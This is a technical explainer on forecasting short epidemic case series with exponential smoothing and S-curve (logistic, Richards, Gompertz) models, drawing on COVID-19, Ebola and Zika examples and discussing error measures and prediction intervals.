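# Exponential smoothing and S-curve models for forecasting short epidemic case series

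## The forecasting problem and the two families of models

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many people an outbreak will infect, hospitalise or kill, and when. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, forecasters know little about how it spreads. Often their only data is a case series, which is a list of reported case counts in time order, usually one per day. Two families of statistical models need only a case series. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of the count and how fast it is growing, then projects that growth forward. An S-curve model fits the counts with a curve that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens at a final total. The two can produce very different forecasts from the same ten or twenty daily counts.

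### New cases and cumulative cases

New cases are those reported in a single period, here a day. Cumulative cases are the running total. The counts below are invented.

| Day | New cases | Cumulative cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 46 |
| 3 | 35 | 81 |
| 4 | 44 | 125 |
| 5 | 58 | 183 |
| 6 | 41 | 224 |
| 7 | 97 | 321 |
| 8 | 92 | 413 |
| 9 | 108 | 521 |
| 10 | 119 | 640 |

Suppose a laboratory closed on day 6 and cleared its backlog on day 7. Reported new cases drop by 17 and then jump by 56, although nothing unusual happened in the epidemic itself. The disturbance is hard to see in the cumulative column because each total includes all the earlier cases and cannot fall unless someone corrects the data. Errors also carry forward, so if ten of the cases on day 3 were really another disease, every total from day 3 onwards is ten too high.

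That smoothness can make a model look far more precise than it is. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise. To estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune, they fitted a simple transmission model first to the new cases and then to the cumulative cases. With cumulative cases, intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so about 25% of the time. Published Ebola models fit this pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* reports that the median interval for the same quantity was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts.

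The problem comes from fitting methods that assume each day's error is independent of the last, because errors in a running total carry over from day to day. It also affects S-curves when forecasters fit them to cumulative cases by least squares, as Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019) did for Zika in Brazil in *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*. Exponential smoothing is probably less affected, since it starts again from the latest total at every step, but that total still includes earlier errors.

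### Short, noisy and revised

Epidemic forecasts are most useful early, when the case series is still short. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, made their first forecast at the end of January 2020 from ten daily totals. With so few counts, one odd day can change the estimated trend, and odd days are common. Reporting delays, expanded testing and the sudden inclusion of British care-home cases all disturbed COVID-19 data, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website where economists answer policy questions. Corrections of earlier errors even produced days with a negative number of new cases.

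China supplied the best-known example in February 2020. Its authorities had confirmed cases only by laboratory test until Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, broadened its definition to include people whom doctors had diagnosed from lung images, as The Hindu reported. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February recorded 14,840 cases from Hubei overnight, of which 13,332 were clinical diagnoses. With the new definition, China's daily count rose more than sevenfold, from 2,015 to 15,151, according to *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*. For consistency, WHO went on counting only laboratory-confirmed cases, and its count of new cases fell by about a tenth, from 2,022 the day before to 1,820.

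This was an extreme instance. China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria, and *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* found no abrupt jumps at the other changes. Even so, a forecaster who sees a sudden rise has to decide whether the epidemic or the way cases are counted has changed, and neither family of models can distinguish the two from the counts alone.

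### How to measure a forecast

Suppose a forecaster on day 9 of the table, with 521 cumulative cases recorded, forecasts 672 for day 10. Day 9 is the forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecaster uses. The horizon, the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast, is one day. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, insists on stating both because errors usually grow with the horizon.

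The actual total on day 10 was 640, so the forecast was 32 cases too high. The absolute percentage error is the size of the error divided by the actual value, here 32/640, or 5%. The average of this error over many forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). If the forecaster had predicted new cases for day 10 instead of the total, the forecast would have been 151 and the actual value 119, so the same 32-case error would have been 27%.

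The cumulative version looks better because its total includes 521 cases that were already known. A forecast that the epidemic would stop on day 9 would be wrong by 100% of the new cases but only 19% of the cumulative ones. In general, the cumulative percentage error equals the new-case percentage error multiplied by the share of the actual total that arrived after the forecast origin. If forecasts are always wrong by 20% of new cases, the cumulative error is 10% when the total doubles between forecasts and under 2% when it rises by a tenth. Part of any improvement in cumulative accuracy over the course of an epidemic therefore comes from the shrinking share of new cases in the total, rather than from better forecasting.

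The difference is just as large in real forecasts. Petropoulos and Makridakis forecast a worldwide case total for 11 March 2020 that was 15,400 too low, or 12.1% of the actual total of almost 127,000. About 88,000 of those cases were already recorded when they made the forecast. Measured against the roughly 39,000 cases added during the ten-day forecast period, the error was about 40%. Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou (2020) report the error both ways in *COVID-19*, a longer study of the same forecasting exercise, which is good practice and not very common.

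Percentage errors have other defects. A forecast of a count can never be more than 100% too low, but it can be too high by any amount (the first of the 2020 forecasts overshot by 388%), so the measure tends to favour methods that forecast low. It also can't be calculated for a day with no new cases, because that would mean dividing by zero. Hyndman, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected that the measures used in two large forecasting competitions could become infinite or undefined in ordinary situations.

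A single number also doesn't show how wrong the forecast might be, so forecasters add a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. If 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten actual values should fall inside them. Chatfield found that intervals tend to be too narrow in practice, mainly because the standard formulas assume that the model is correct and that the future will resemble the past. Uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters can also matter when there are fewer than about 50 observations, and an early epidemic series is nearly always shorter than that.

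### Two ways to extend a series

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level and trend, and revises both whenever a new count arrives, giving geometrically less weight to older data. The trend can be an amount to add each day or a growth factor to multiply by. With a level of 640 and a growth factor of 1.2, the forecast is 768 for tomorrow, 922 for the day after and 3,963 for ten days ahead, and it keeps growing without limit. A forecaster who expects a slowdown can damp the trend, so that it shrinks at each step ahead. Without damping, the forecasts slow only after the slowdown appears in the data.

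S-curve models describe cumulative cases over a whole epidemic wave. The total rises slowly while few people are infected, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its final value, called the ceiling. The curve is steepest at the inflection point, when new cases peak. The logistic curve is the simplest of these models and is symmetric around that point, while the Gompertz and Richards curves allow asymmetry. To fit a curve, a forecaster finds the ceiling, growth rate and inflection date that bring it closest to the data. Even a forecast for tomorrow therefore depends on an estimate of how the wave will end.

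### The disagreement of March 2020

Petropoulos and Makridakis wrote that their models "assume that the trend will continue indefinitely". They called this assumption pragmatic and said it contradicted work with logistic curves, which assumes that cumulative cases converge to a finite ceiling.

They did not take the first assumption literally, which would have been absurd. They forecast ten days ahead and re-estimated the model every ten days. They also admitted that their first forecast did not account for future efforts worldwide to control the virus. They chose a multiplicative trend partly because they thought it better to forecast too many cases than too few, and they kept it on some occasions when an additive trend did better on a standard statistical criterion. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, who also published live extrapolations, made a weaker assumption in *Short-term forecasting of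 the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020). They assumed only that the underlying trend was informative about the short term.

The contrast between "indefinitely" and "convergence" runs together three questions which have different answers.

Nobody in this debate disputes that growth at a constant rate must eventually end, since 640 cases growing by 20% a day would outnumber the world's population within 90 days. But they can dispute whether an outbreak is over when one wave flattens. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* describes how SARS levelled off in Toronto in 2003 and then escalated again. A ceiling fitted to the first wave would have described that wave fairly well but underestimated the size of the whole outbreak.

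Whether early data reveal the ceiling is a separate question. *The Difficulties of Predicting the Outbreak Sizes of Epidemics* (2005) reports WHO's view that forecasting will save the most lives when it can predict an outbreak's final size, and researchers' admission that this is notoriously hard. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that the final size cannot be predicted with any precision before the peak. They took a standard model in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered, added confinement, and fitted it to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. At one end of the 95% interval the curve flattened, and at the other exponential growth continued at a different rate. The model gave a 26% chance that confinement would produce a peak.

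Spain did reach a peak around 18 April, but that does not refute the 26%, because the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the last data point. Castro and colleagues provided stronger evidence by fitting the model to simulated data with no noise or gaps. The forecasts still varied widely, so better reporting would not have solved the problem. They also showed that a visible bend in the curve is weak evidence that a peak is coming, since growth can slow for a while and then settle at a new exponential rate. These results come from one model, and forecasting is hardest when confinement is only just strong enough or just too weak to stop the spread.

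Estimates improve later in an epidemic. For Zika, Zhao and colleagues found that the estimated final size stabilized once the data extended past the inflection point. But forecasters do not know at the time that they have passed this point. The Toronto analysis could identify each turning point only five to ten days after it happened.

We can check whether the ceiling matters ten days ahead by extending the invented series with logistic curves that have different ceilings. Each curve starts at 640 cases, growing by 20% a day at that point.

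| Ceiling | Forecast for tomorrow | Forecast for ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 762 | 1,746 |
| 10,000 | 767 | 3,241 |
| 1,000,000 | 768 | 3,954 |
| none (constant growth factor) | 768 | 3,963 |

The ceiling on total cases doesn't matter for a forecast one day ahead. It doesn't matter ten days ahead either if the outbreak is still very far below it, but it more than halves the forecast if the outbreak is already a third of the way there. Even though every epidemic ends, it is therefore reasonable to ignore the ceiling in a ten-day forecast when the end is not near, but it is hard to tell from early data whether it is.

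### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical analysis can establish what a model must forecast once its parameters are fixed, and whether even perfect data would determine those parameters, but not how often real outbreaks resemble the model. General forecasting competitions provide empirical evidence by running many methods under the same rules on a great many series (100,000 in the M4 competition), which is enough to show which kinds of trend forecast well on short series. Most of those series come from business and economics, though, where growth of 20% a day is rare and governments do not intervene to stop it.

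Forecasts published live during an outbreak are the hardest to make look better than they were, because nobody can adjust them to fit data that did not yet exist. It is still necessary to check which forecasts were live. Petropoulos and colleagues published their case forecasts live, but produced the first seven rounds of death forecasts afterwards. Live exercises are also small. Theirs had twelve rounds on one worldwide series, and a large error may mean that the method was poor or that a lockdown worked. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* notes that researchers have rarely gone back to check outbreak forecasts, so there is no long record to draw on.

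Comparing methods on the same outbreaks removes one source of confusion, because every method faces the same difficulties. But researchers usually make these comparisons afterwards, with corrected data and the knowledge that the wave flattened, which can favour S-curves before anyone has fitted a model. The choice of outbreaks and competing methods also matters. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, criticise studies that test a method on a few more or less randomly picked series and never compare it with a simple benchmark. A fair comparison would use many outbreaks, including some in which cases rose again, and would move the forecast origin forward through each one, using only the data available at each date.

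## How exponential smoothing represents a trend

The trend that Petropoulos and Makridakis wrote would continue indefinitely comes from one member of the exponential smoothing family. In other members, the trend flattens out. All of them use the same rule for averaging old and new data, but they differ in the assumed change in level from one day to the next.

### From a level to a trend

Robert Brown devised the rule for the US Navy in 1944 to track submarines, and later used it to forecast demand for spare parts, according to Gardner (2006), in *Exponential smoothing*. Forecasters now call it simple exponential smoothing. After each new count yₜ, the level L moves part of the way towards that count:

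Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁

The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8, an old level of 521 and a new count of 640 give a new level of 616. Substituting the same equation for Lₜ₋₁, Lₜ₋₂ and so on shows that the level is a weighted average of every past count, with weights of 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on going back in time. The model has no trend, so its forecast for every future day is Lₜ.

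This works badly on a rising series. If a total rises by d cases every day, the level settles d(1 − α)/α below the latest count, and tomorrow's forecast is d/α too low. With 100 new cases a day and α at 0.8, the forecast is 125 cases too low.

Charles Holt, working independently of Brown in the 1950s, fixed this lag by smoothing the trend as well. His method keeps a second running average, T, of how much the level rises each day, and adds T to the old level before comparing the sum with the new count. A second smoothing parameter, γ, sets how quickly T responds to recent changes. The forecast is a straight line, and the lag disappears when the total rises steadily.

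Straight-line forecasts tend to overshoot at long horizons, so Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, multiplied the trend T by a damping parameter φ at each step ahead. Tomorrow's forecast adds φT to the level, the next day's adds a further φ²T, and so on. When φ is 0 there is no trend, and when it is 1 the method is Holt's. Between 0 and 1, the daily additions shrink geometrically, so the forecast approaches a limit. Above 1, the trend becomes exponential, which they called "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

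In 1969, Pegels proposed a more direct way to represent exponential growth. His method smooths the ratio of each level to the one before it, rather than the difference, and so estimates a growth factor R. Taylor added damping to the method in *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003) by raising R to the power φ, which pulls the growth factor towards 1. He suspected that Holt's more cautious forecasts would be safer across a large set of different series, even if most real trends were multiplicative.

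The table gives the full equations, following Gardner. F(h) is the forecast h days ahead, and s = φ + φ² + … + φ^h.

| Trend | New level Lₜ | New trend | F(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁ | – | Lₜ |
| Additive (Holt) | αyₜ + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁) | Tₜ = γ(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)Tₜ₋₁ | Lₜ + hTₜ |
| Damped additive (Gardner and McKenzie) | αyₜ + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁) | Tₜ = γ(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)φTₜ₋₁ | Lₜ + sTₜ |
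| Multiplicative (Pegels) | αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁Rₜ₋₁ | Rₜ = γ(Lₜ/Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)Rₜ₋₁ | LₜRₜ^h |
| Damped multiplicative (Taylor) | αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁Rₜ₋₁^φ | Rₜ = γ(Lₜ/Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)Rₜ₋₁^φ | LₜRₜ^s |

As the horizon grows, s approaches φ/(1 − φ). The damped additive forecast therefore approaches Lₜ + Tₜφ/(1 − φ), and the damped multiplicative forecast approaches Lₜ × Rₜ^(φ/(1 − φ)). Without damping, the forecast rises forever, in a straight line if the additive trend is positive and exponentially if the growth factor is above 1.

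### The same outbreak under five trends

Suppose the level is 1,000 cumulative cases and the trend is either 200 cases a day or a growth factor of 1.2, which both mean 200 more cases tomorrow. The damping parameter is 0.9.

| Trend | 1 day ahead | 10 days ahead | 30 days ahead | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Additive | 1,200 | 3,000 | 7,000 | none |
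| Damped additive | 1,180 | 2,172 | 2,724 | 2,800 |
| Multiplicative | 1,200 | 6,192 | about 237,400 | none |
| Damped multiplicative | 1,178 | 2,912 | 4,813 | 5,160 |

The four methods with a trend give forecasts for the next day that are within 2% of each other. Ten days ahead, the highest forecast is almost three times the lowest, and thirty days ahead it is 87 times the lowest.

Damping starts at the first step here, but some software starts it later. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002) starts it at the second step. With the same numbers, that would raise the ten-day damped forecasts to 2,303 and 3,279, and the limits to 3,000 and 6,192. Gardner found no statistical reason for the delay in his 2005 preprint. In the published version, he added that for the damped additive trend the choice doesn't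 change the forecasts if the starting values and parameters are fitted together by least squares, because the estimated trend shrinks to compensate. The choice does matter when someone copies a value of φ or T from one program to another.

### Does exponential smoothing converge?

Both damped types level off, so exponential smoothing assumes no convergence only when the trend is undamped. The damped multiplicative forecast is an S-curve. In the example, it is a Gompertz curve whose daily increase rises from 178 cases on the first day to 200 on the fifth and then shrinks.

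The limit is a poor estimate of an epidemic's final size, however, because it depends so heavily on φ. These are the damped multiplicative forecasts for the same outbreak with other values:

| φ | 10 days ahead | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,917 | 2,074 |
| 0.90 | 2,912 | 5,160 |
| 0.95 | 4,015 | about 31,900 |
| 0.98 | 5,125 | about 7.6 million |

Raising φ from 0.80 to 0.98 multiplies the ten-day forecast by 2.7 and the limit by more than 3,600. For a given growth factor and φ, the limit is a fixed multiple of the current level, so it rises as the outbreak grows. Forecasters use damping to make a cautious forecast of the next week or two, and the final total is a by-product of that forecast.

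The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster smooths new or cumulative cases. If a damped trend is applied to new cases, the daily count levels off, usually above zero, and the cumulative total then rises indefinitely in a straight line. With an undamped multiplicative trend, the cumulative total can converge if new cases are already falling. For example, with 1,000 new cases today and a growth factor of 0.9, the forecasts for all future days add up to 9,000. Petropoulos and Makridakis smoothed cumulative cases, for which a constant growth factor above 1 produces a forecast with no ceiling.

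### ETS(M,M,N) line by line

Everything so far produces a single number for each future day. To get a prediction interval, a forecaster needs a model of the errors as well. Hyndman and colleagues showed that each smoothing method gives the same forecasts as a state-space model, which describes how an unobserved level and trend generate each observation. The letters in ETS stand for error, trend and seasonality, so ETS(M,M,N) has multiplicative error, multiplicative trend and no seasonality. Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, give the equations for a version with seasonality. Without it, they become:

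yₜ = Lₜ₋₁Rₜ₋₁(1 + εₜ)

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁Rₜ₋₁(1 + αεₜ)

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁(1 + βεₜ)

The first equation makes today's count equal to yesterday's level times the growth factor, plus or minus a percentage error εₜ. A typical error of 5% means 32 cases when the total is 640 and 3,000 when it is 60,000. The other two equations adjust the level and the growth factor, each by part of that error. They are Pegels's updates in another form, with β equal to αγ.

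In the invented case series, the forecast of 672 for day 10 implied a growth factor of 1.29, and the actual total of 640 was 4.8% lower than forecast. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the level becomes 646 and the growth factor falls to 1.265. This small change in the growth factor lowers the forecast for ten days later from about 8,250 to about 6,800, because that forecast multiplies the level by the growth factor ten times.

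To fit the model, the forecaster tries values for α, β, the starting level L₀ and the starting growth factor R₀, runs the equations through the data and records the one-day-ahead errors. The best values are those with the highest likelihood, meaning those under which the observed counts were most probable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that amounts to minimising

n log(Σεₜ²) + 2Σ log(Lₜ₋₁Rₜ₋₁)

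where n is the number of observations. The first term is smaller when the percentage errors are smaller. The second is needed because the model divides each error by the forecast, so without it high forecasts would have an unfair advantage. A computer searches for the minimum, and Gardner advises starting the search from several points because it can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

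Fitting percentage errors gives the earliest counts in an epidemic, which are often the least reliable, much more influence than they would have under an additive error. A miss of ten cases counts for far more on day 2, when the total is 46, than on day 10, when it is 640.

### Intervals by simulation

No formula gives the prediction intervals of ETS(M,M,N), so Petropoulos and colleagues simulated them. The computer starts from the latest level and growth factor, draws a random error for the next day from a normal distribution, updates the level and growth factor, and repeats these steps for each day up to the horizon. After thousands of such paths, the 90% interval is the range that remains when the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of simulated totals are left out.

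These intervals widen quickly because errors in the growth factor compound. An error tomorrow changes the growth factor for every later day, so the day-ten forecast includes it nine times. With daily errors of 5%, α at 0.8 and β at 0.4, a small-error approximation gives a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 14,300 around a ten-day forecast of 6,800. If β is zero, which treats the growth factor as fixed, the interval is only about 5,500 to 8,400.

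Petropoulos and colleagues ran into this problem during their live exercise. They noticed that small smoothing parameters could make the intervals too narrow, so they raised the lower limit on those parameters from their eighth round of case forecasts onwards. They had also chosen a multiplicative error, partly because it usually gives wider intervals than an additive one and they preferred to overstate the uncertainty. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that the width of the intervals depended on the forecasters' judgement as well as the data.

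Simulated totals can also fall, which a real running total can't do. When growth is only 1% or 2% a day and errors are 5%, many simulated paths fall at some point, and the lower end of the interval can be below the number of cases already reported.

### Models with infinite forecast variance

Some close relatives of this model have a more basic fault, which is infinite forecast variance. Hyndman and Akram (2006) showed in *Some Nonlinear Exponential Smoothing Models are Unstable* that eleven of the thirty models in the family have it. These are the nine models that combine an additive error with a multiplicative trend or multiplicative seasonality, and the two that combine multiplicative error and trend with additive seasonality. Hyndman and Akram concluded that a multiplicative trend should always come with a multiplicative error. ETS(M,M,N) satisfies that rule and is not one of the eleven.

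Akram and colleagues explain the fault using ETS(A,M,N), which differs from ETS(M,M,N) only in its error. Its errors are numbers of cases rather than percentages, so the update for the growth factor has to divide by the level:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + βεₜ/Lₜ₋₁

A normally distributed error can push the level arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by that level produces an enormous growth factor. This is very unlikely, but the possible values are so extreme that forecasts three or more steps ahead have infinite variance and an undefined mean. ETS(M,M,N) updates only by multiplication, so its forecast variance stays finite at any finite horizon.

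This matters more the closer the series is to zero. With 640 cumulative cases and errors of about 30, the level would have to fall about twenty standard deviations to reach zero, so a simulation of ordinary size would never show the problem. The risk is more serious for new cases in a small outbreak, where counts of two or three are common.

ETS(M,M,N) can be unreliable at long horizons even when its variance is finite. Akram and colleagues found that intervals based on a normal distribution get steadily worse as the horizon lengthens. In one of their examples, with no trend, a level of 100 and a large error variance, the normal interval ten steps ahead ran from −88 to 288. With lognormal errors, which keep the series positive, it ran from 15 to 657. Petropoulos and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem because they assumed normality only for each day's error and simulated how the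 errors compound, which produces a skewed distribution.

Simulated paths can also shrink towards zero in very long simulations. Akram and colleagues proved that this eventually happens in a trendless model with multiplicative errors, even though the average of the paths stays constant. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves a series 1% lower, and such losses accumulate. In ETS(M,M,N) the growth factor shrinks in this way, so the simulated total would eventually collapse. But the paths that Akram and colleagues plotted ran for 2,000 steps, and the effect is negligible over ten days.

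### What ten observations can determine

ETS(M,M,N) has five unknown quantities: α, β, the starting level, the starting growth factor and the size of the errors. Damping adds a sixth. Petropoulos and Makridakis made their first forecast from ten daily totals. The forecast was 209,000 cases, with a 90% interval from about 38,000 to 534,000. The actual total was just under 43,000, inside the interval but near its lower end.

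Ten totals are enough to estimate the current level fairly well, because the latest total is itself a good estimate, but they give a much less precise estimate of the growth factor. In the invented series, average daily growth was 28% over the last five days, 26% over the last three and 23% on the last day alone. Extending these rates for ten days gives about 7,800, 6,400 and 5,000 cases. The smoothing parameters control how far back the average reaches, and estimating them requires data that show whether past changes in growth lasted. Ten observations contain few such changes, and the most obvious one here comes from the laboratory closure on day 6.

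Cumulative cases can also appear to slow down just because counting has recently begun. Suppose new cases begin at 20 and grow by 20% a day. The running total grows by 120% on the second day, 65% on the third and 47% on the fourth, and gradually approaches 20%. A model fitted to cumulative cases from the first day would start with a growth factor that is much too high and would then have to be lowered, even though the epidemic has not slowed.

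Damping is even harder to estimate. From a level of 1,000 cases, a growth factor of 1.2 with no damping and one of 1.225 with φ at 0.9 both forecast 1,200 cases for tomorrow, but they forecast 6,192 and 3,279 for ten days ahead. The likelihood uses only one-day-ahead errors, so it can distinguish the two only indirectly, through how the growth factor changes over the series, and ten noisy counts will rarely be enough to tell them apart.

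Starting values have more influence when the smoothing parameters are small. If γ is 0.1, the starting growth factor still has about 35% of the weight in the trend equation after ten days. Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Gardner and McKenzie tested Holt's method on 1,001 series, taking the starting level and trend from a straight line fitted to the data. Their average error was 18.1%, against 22.9% in an earlier study that used the same method and series but got its starting values by running the forecasts backwards. The median error was 8.8% in both, so the better starting values probably helped mainly by preventing a few very bad forecasts. Gardner describes a later re-examination of those series that found little difference in average accuracy between several ways of choosing starting values. It included a warning that this might not hold for individual series,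 especially those with outliers, and an early epidemic is a single series that often has them.

The simulated intervals leave out all of this uncertainty, because they take the estimated parameters as correct and add only future random errors.

### Choosing the type of trend

Statisticians usually choose between trends with an information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds two points per parameter to a likelihood-based measure of misfit, and the model with the lowest score is chosen. Snyder and Ord (2009) report that AIC works slightly better, on average, than testing the methods on data held back from the fitting, and a series of ten observations leaves very little data to hold back.

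The AIC also works less well on short series. For a model with additive errors, an extra parameter lowers the AIC on fifty observations if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than about 4%. On ten observations, the reduction must be more than about 18%, so the AIC selects a damped trend only if it fits much better than an undamped one. Snyder and Ord also raise the unresolved question of whether starting values should count as parameters. If they do, adding a trend to simple smoothing adds two parameters instead of one, and on ten observations it must reduce the squared errors by about 33%. Additive and multiplicative trends have the same number of parameters, so the choice between them depends entirely on fit, which can be almost the same for a straight line and a gentle exponential over ten days.

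Other automatic selection rules have not done clearly better. Gardner calls the research on choosing between smoothing methods inconclusive and cites a test of three such rules on 103 short annual series and 29 others. The rules often selected different methods, and none reliably identified when damping was appropriate. Damped trends did better on series with strong trends than on the series for which the rules recommended them.

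Petropoulos and colleagues instead used judgement to choose a model. They saw no seasonal pattern in the worldwide totals, thought the growth was exponential by nature and wanted wide intervals. ETS(M,M,N) was the only model that met all three conditions. An automatic procedure would probably never have considered it, because most forecasting software excludes multiplicative trends by default, as their forecasts can grow explosively. *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, a section of an OTexts forecasting textbook, also omits them because they "tend to produce poor forecasts". That advice comes from general forecasting, and Petropoulos and colleagues were betting that the early weeks of a pandemic were an exception.

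## What S-curve models assume about the final size

Unlike an undamped trend, an S-curve model assumes that growth slows from the start, at a pace that depends on the final number of cases. There are good reasons to expect a curve of roughly this shape, but curves with very different final sizes can have nearly the same early counts.

### The logistic curve

The logistic curve comes from a single equation for cumulative cases C:

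C′ = rC(1 − C/K)

Here C′ is the number of new cases per day, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While C is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As C rises, the bracket shrinks, and new cases stop when C reaches K. Ponciano, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Regional Waves and Spread Risk Assessment*, divide both sides by C, which makes it easier to see the assumption that the growth rate falls in a straight line as cases accumulate, from r at the start to zero at the ceiling.

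If the total on day 0 is C₀, the solution is

C(t) = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt)), where A = (K − C₀)/C₀

Suppose C₀ is 100, r is 0.2 and K is 10,000. Cases grow by about 22% a day at first. New cases peak at the inflection point, where the total is 5,000 (K/2). This happens on day 23 (ln(A)/r), with 500 new cases a day (rK/4). The curve is symmetric, so new cases fall after day 23 exactly as they rose before it. Anyone who recognises the peak of a truly logistic epidemic can therefore double the current total to get the final size.

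### Asymmetric curves

Many waves fall more slowly than they rise. The Richards curve allows for this with an extra exponent, a:

C′ = rC[1 − (C/K)^a]

The solution of the Richards model is C(t) = K[1 + ae^(−ar(t − τ))]^(−1/a), where K is the final size and τ is the date of the inflection point. New cases peak when the total reaches K(1 + a)^(−1/a), as Congdon (2020) notes in *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*. When a = 1, the curve is logistic and the peak comes at half of K. The peak comes at 58% of K when a = 2 and at 44% when a = 0.5.

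Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, fitted the Richards curve to mpox, Ebola and COVID-19 outbreaks and estimated the shape parameter *a* as 0.36, 0.38 and 0.089. With those values, new cases peak when the cumulative total reaches 43%, 43% and 38% of its final size. If the fitted curves are right, doubling the cumulative total at the peak would have underestimated the final size by about 15% for mpox and Ebola and 23% for COVID-19.

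The Gompertz curve is asymmetric without an extra parameter. Its equation is C′ = bC ln(K/C), but an equivalent form is more revealing:

C′ = rCe^(−bt)

In the Gompertz curve, the growth rate starts at r and falls by the same percentage every day, regardless of the number of cases. Cumulative cases follow C(t) = C₀exp[(r/b)(1 − e^(−bt))], which approaches a ceiling of C₀e^(r/b), and new cases peak when the cumulative count reaches 37% of that ceiling. This is the continuous form of the damped multiplicative trend, with φ = e^(−b), so its ceiling is just as sensitive to small changes in φ. All of these curves keep their parameters fixed for the whole wave, though some later models let the Gompertz parameters change over time.

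### Growth slower than exponential

The logistic curve starts out almost exponentially, which many outbreaks do not. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, therefore proposed a model with no ceiling but with an exponent p between 0 and 1:

C′ = rC^p

Growth is exponential if p is 1, and the number of new cases is the same every day if p is 0. For any p below 1, the solution is C(t) = [C₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)rt]^(1/(1−p)), so at p = 0.5 new cases rise in a straight line. The table shows outbreaks that all start with 100 cases and 20 new cases a day.

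| p | Total on day 10 | Total on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 739 | about 16.3 million |
| 0.95 | 673 | about 1.2 million |
| 0.9 | 619 | about 266,000 |
| 0.8 | 538 | about 45,400 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 4,900 |
| 0 | 300 | 1,300 |

Viboud and colleagues fitted the model to the early growth of 20 outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61, with estimates ranging from 0.14 for Ebola in Bomi district, Liberia, to 0.98 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco. They suggest that diseases spread by close contact soon run short of new people to infect within each cluster of contacts, and that control measures and changes in behaviour also slow growth. The outbreaks were a convenience sample, and many of the estimates are imprecise. For Guéckédou in Guinea, where the West African Ebola epidemic probably began, the 95% interval was 0.31 to 1. The method also needs data from three to five generations of infection,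 which takes six to ten weeks for Ebola.

A falling percentage growth rate doesn't prove that the total number of cases has a ceiling. At p = 0.8, daily growth falls from 20% to about 6% by day 60, but the number of new cases is still rising and the total has no limit.

The generalised logistic model, C′ = rC^p(1 − C/K), combines the assumptions of slow early growth and a ceiling. Replacing C/K with (C/K)^a gives the generalised Richards model. Each added exponent makes the curve more flexible but adds another parameter to estimate from a short series.

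### Why waves level off

The logistic shape follows from a simple model in which a closed population of N people mixes evenly and anyone infected stays infectious. Each infected person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible, but once C people have been infected, only a share 1 − C/N still is. New cases per day are then βC(1 − C/N), which is the logistic equation with N as its ceiling. If people recover, the match is only approximate. Ponciano and colleagues point to a similar result from ecology, where a population living on one limited nutrient, which corresponds to susceptible people in an epidemic, grows roughly along a logistic curve.

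This explains the curve's shape better than its ceiling. If a wave ends because it runs out of susceptible people, a large share of the population must have caught the disease. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) write in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, the journal version of their study of Spain, that this had not happened in most countries by July 2020. Lockdowns and more cautious behaviour can flatten a curve much earlier, but then K depends on the measures in force and how well people follow them, rather than being a fixed property of the disease or the population.

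A ceiling of this kind fails when conditions change. In Britain, Congdon found a slow decline after the first COVID-19 peak and then a rise after the government relaxed its lockdown. A new variant can also make cases rise again if it spreads more easily or infects people who were immune to the old one.

The disease can also reach new places. Guatemala's national curve had one clear first peak, in mid-July 2020. But when Ponciano and colleagues fitted a Richards curve to each of the country's 22 departments, the inflection points ranged from day 57 to day 174 of the study period. Data from the early departments alone would have been little help in predicting the size of waves that had barely begun elsewhere.

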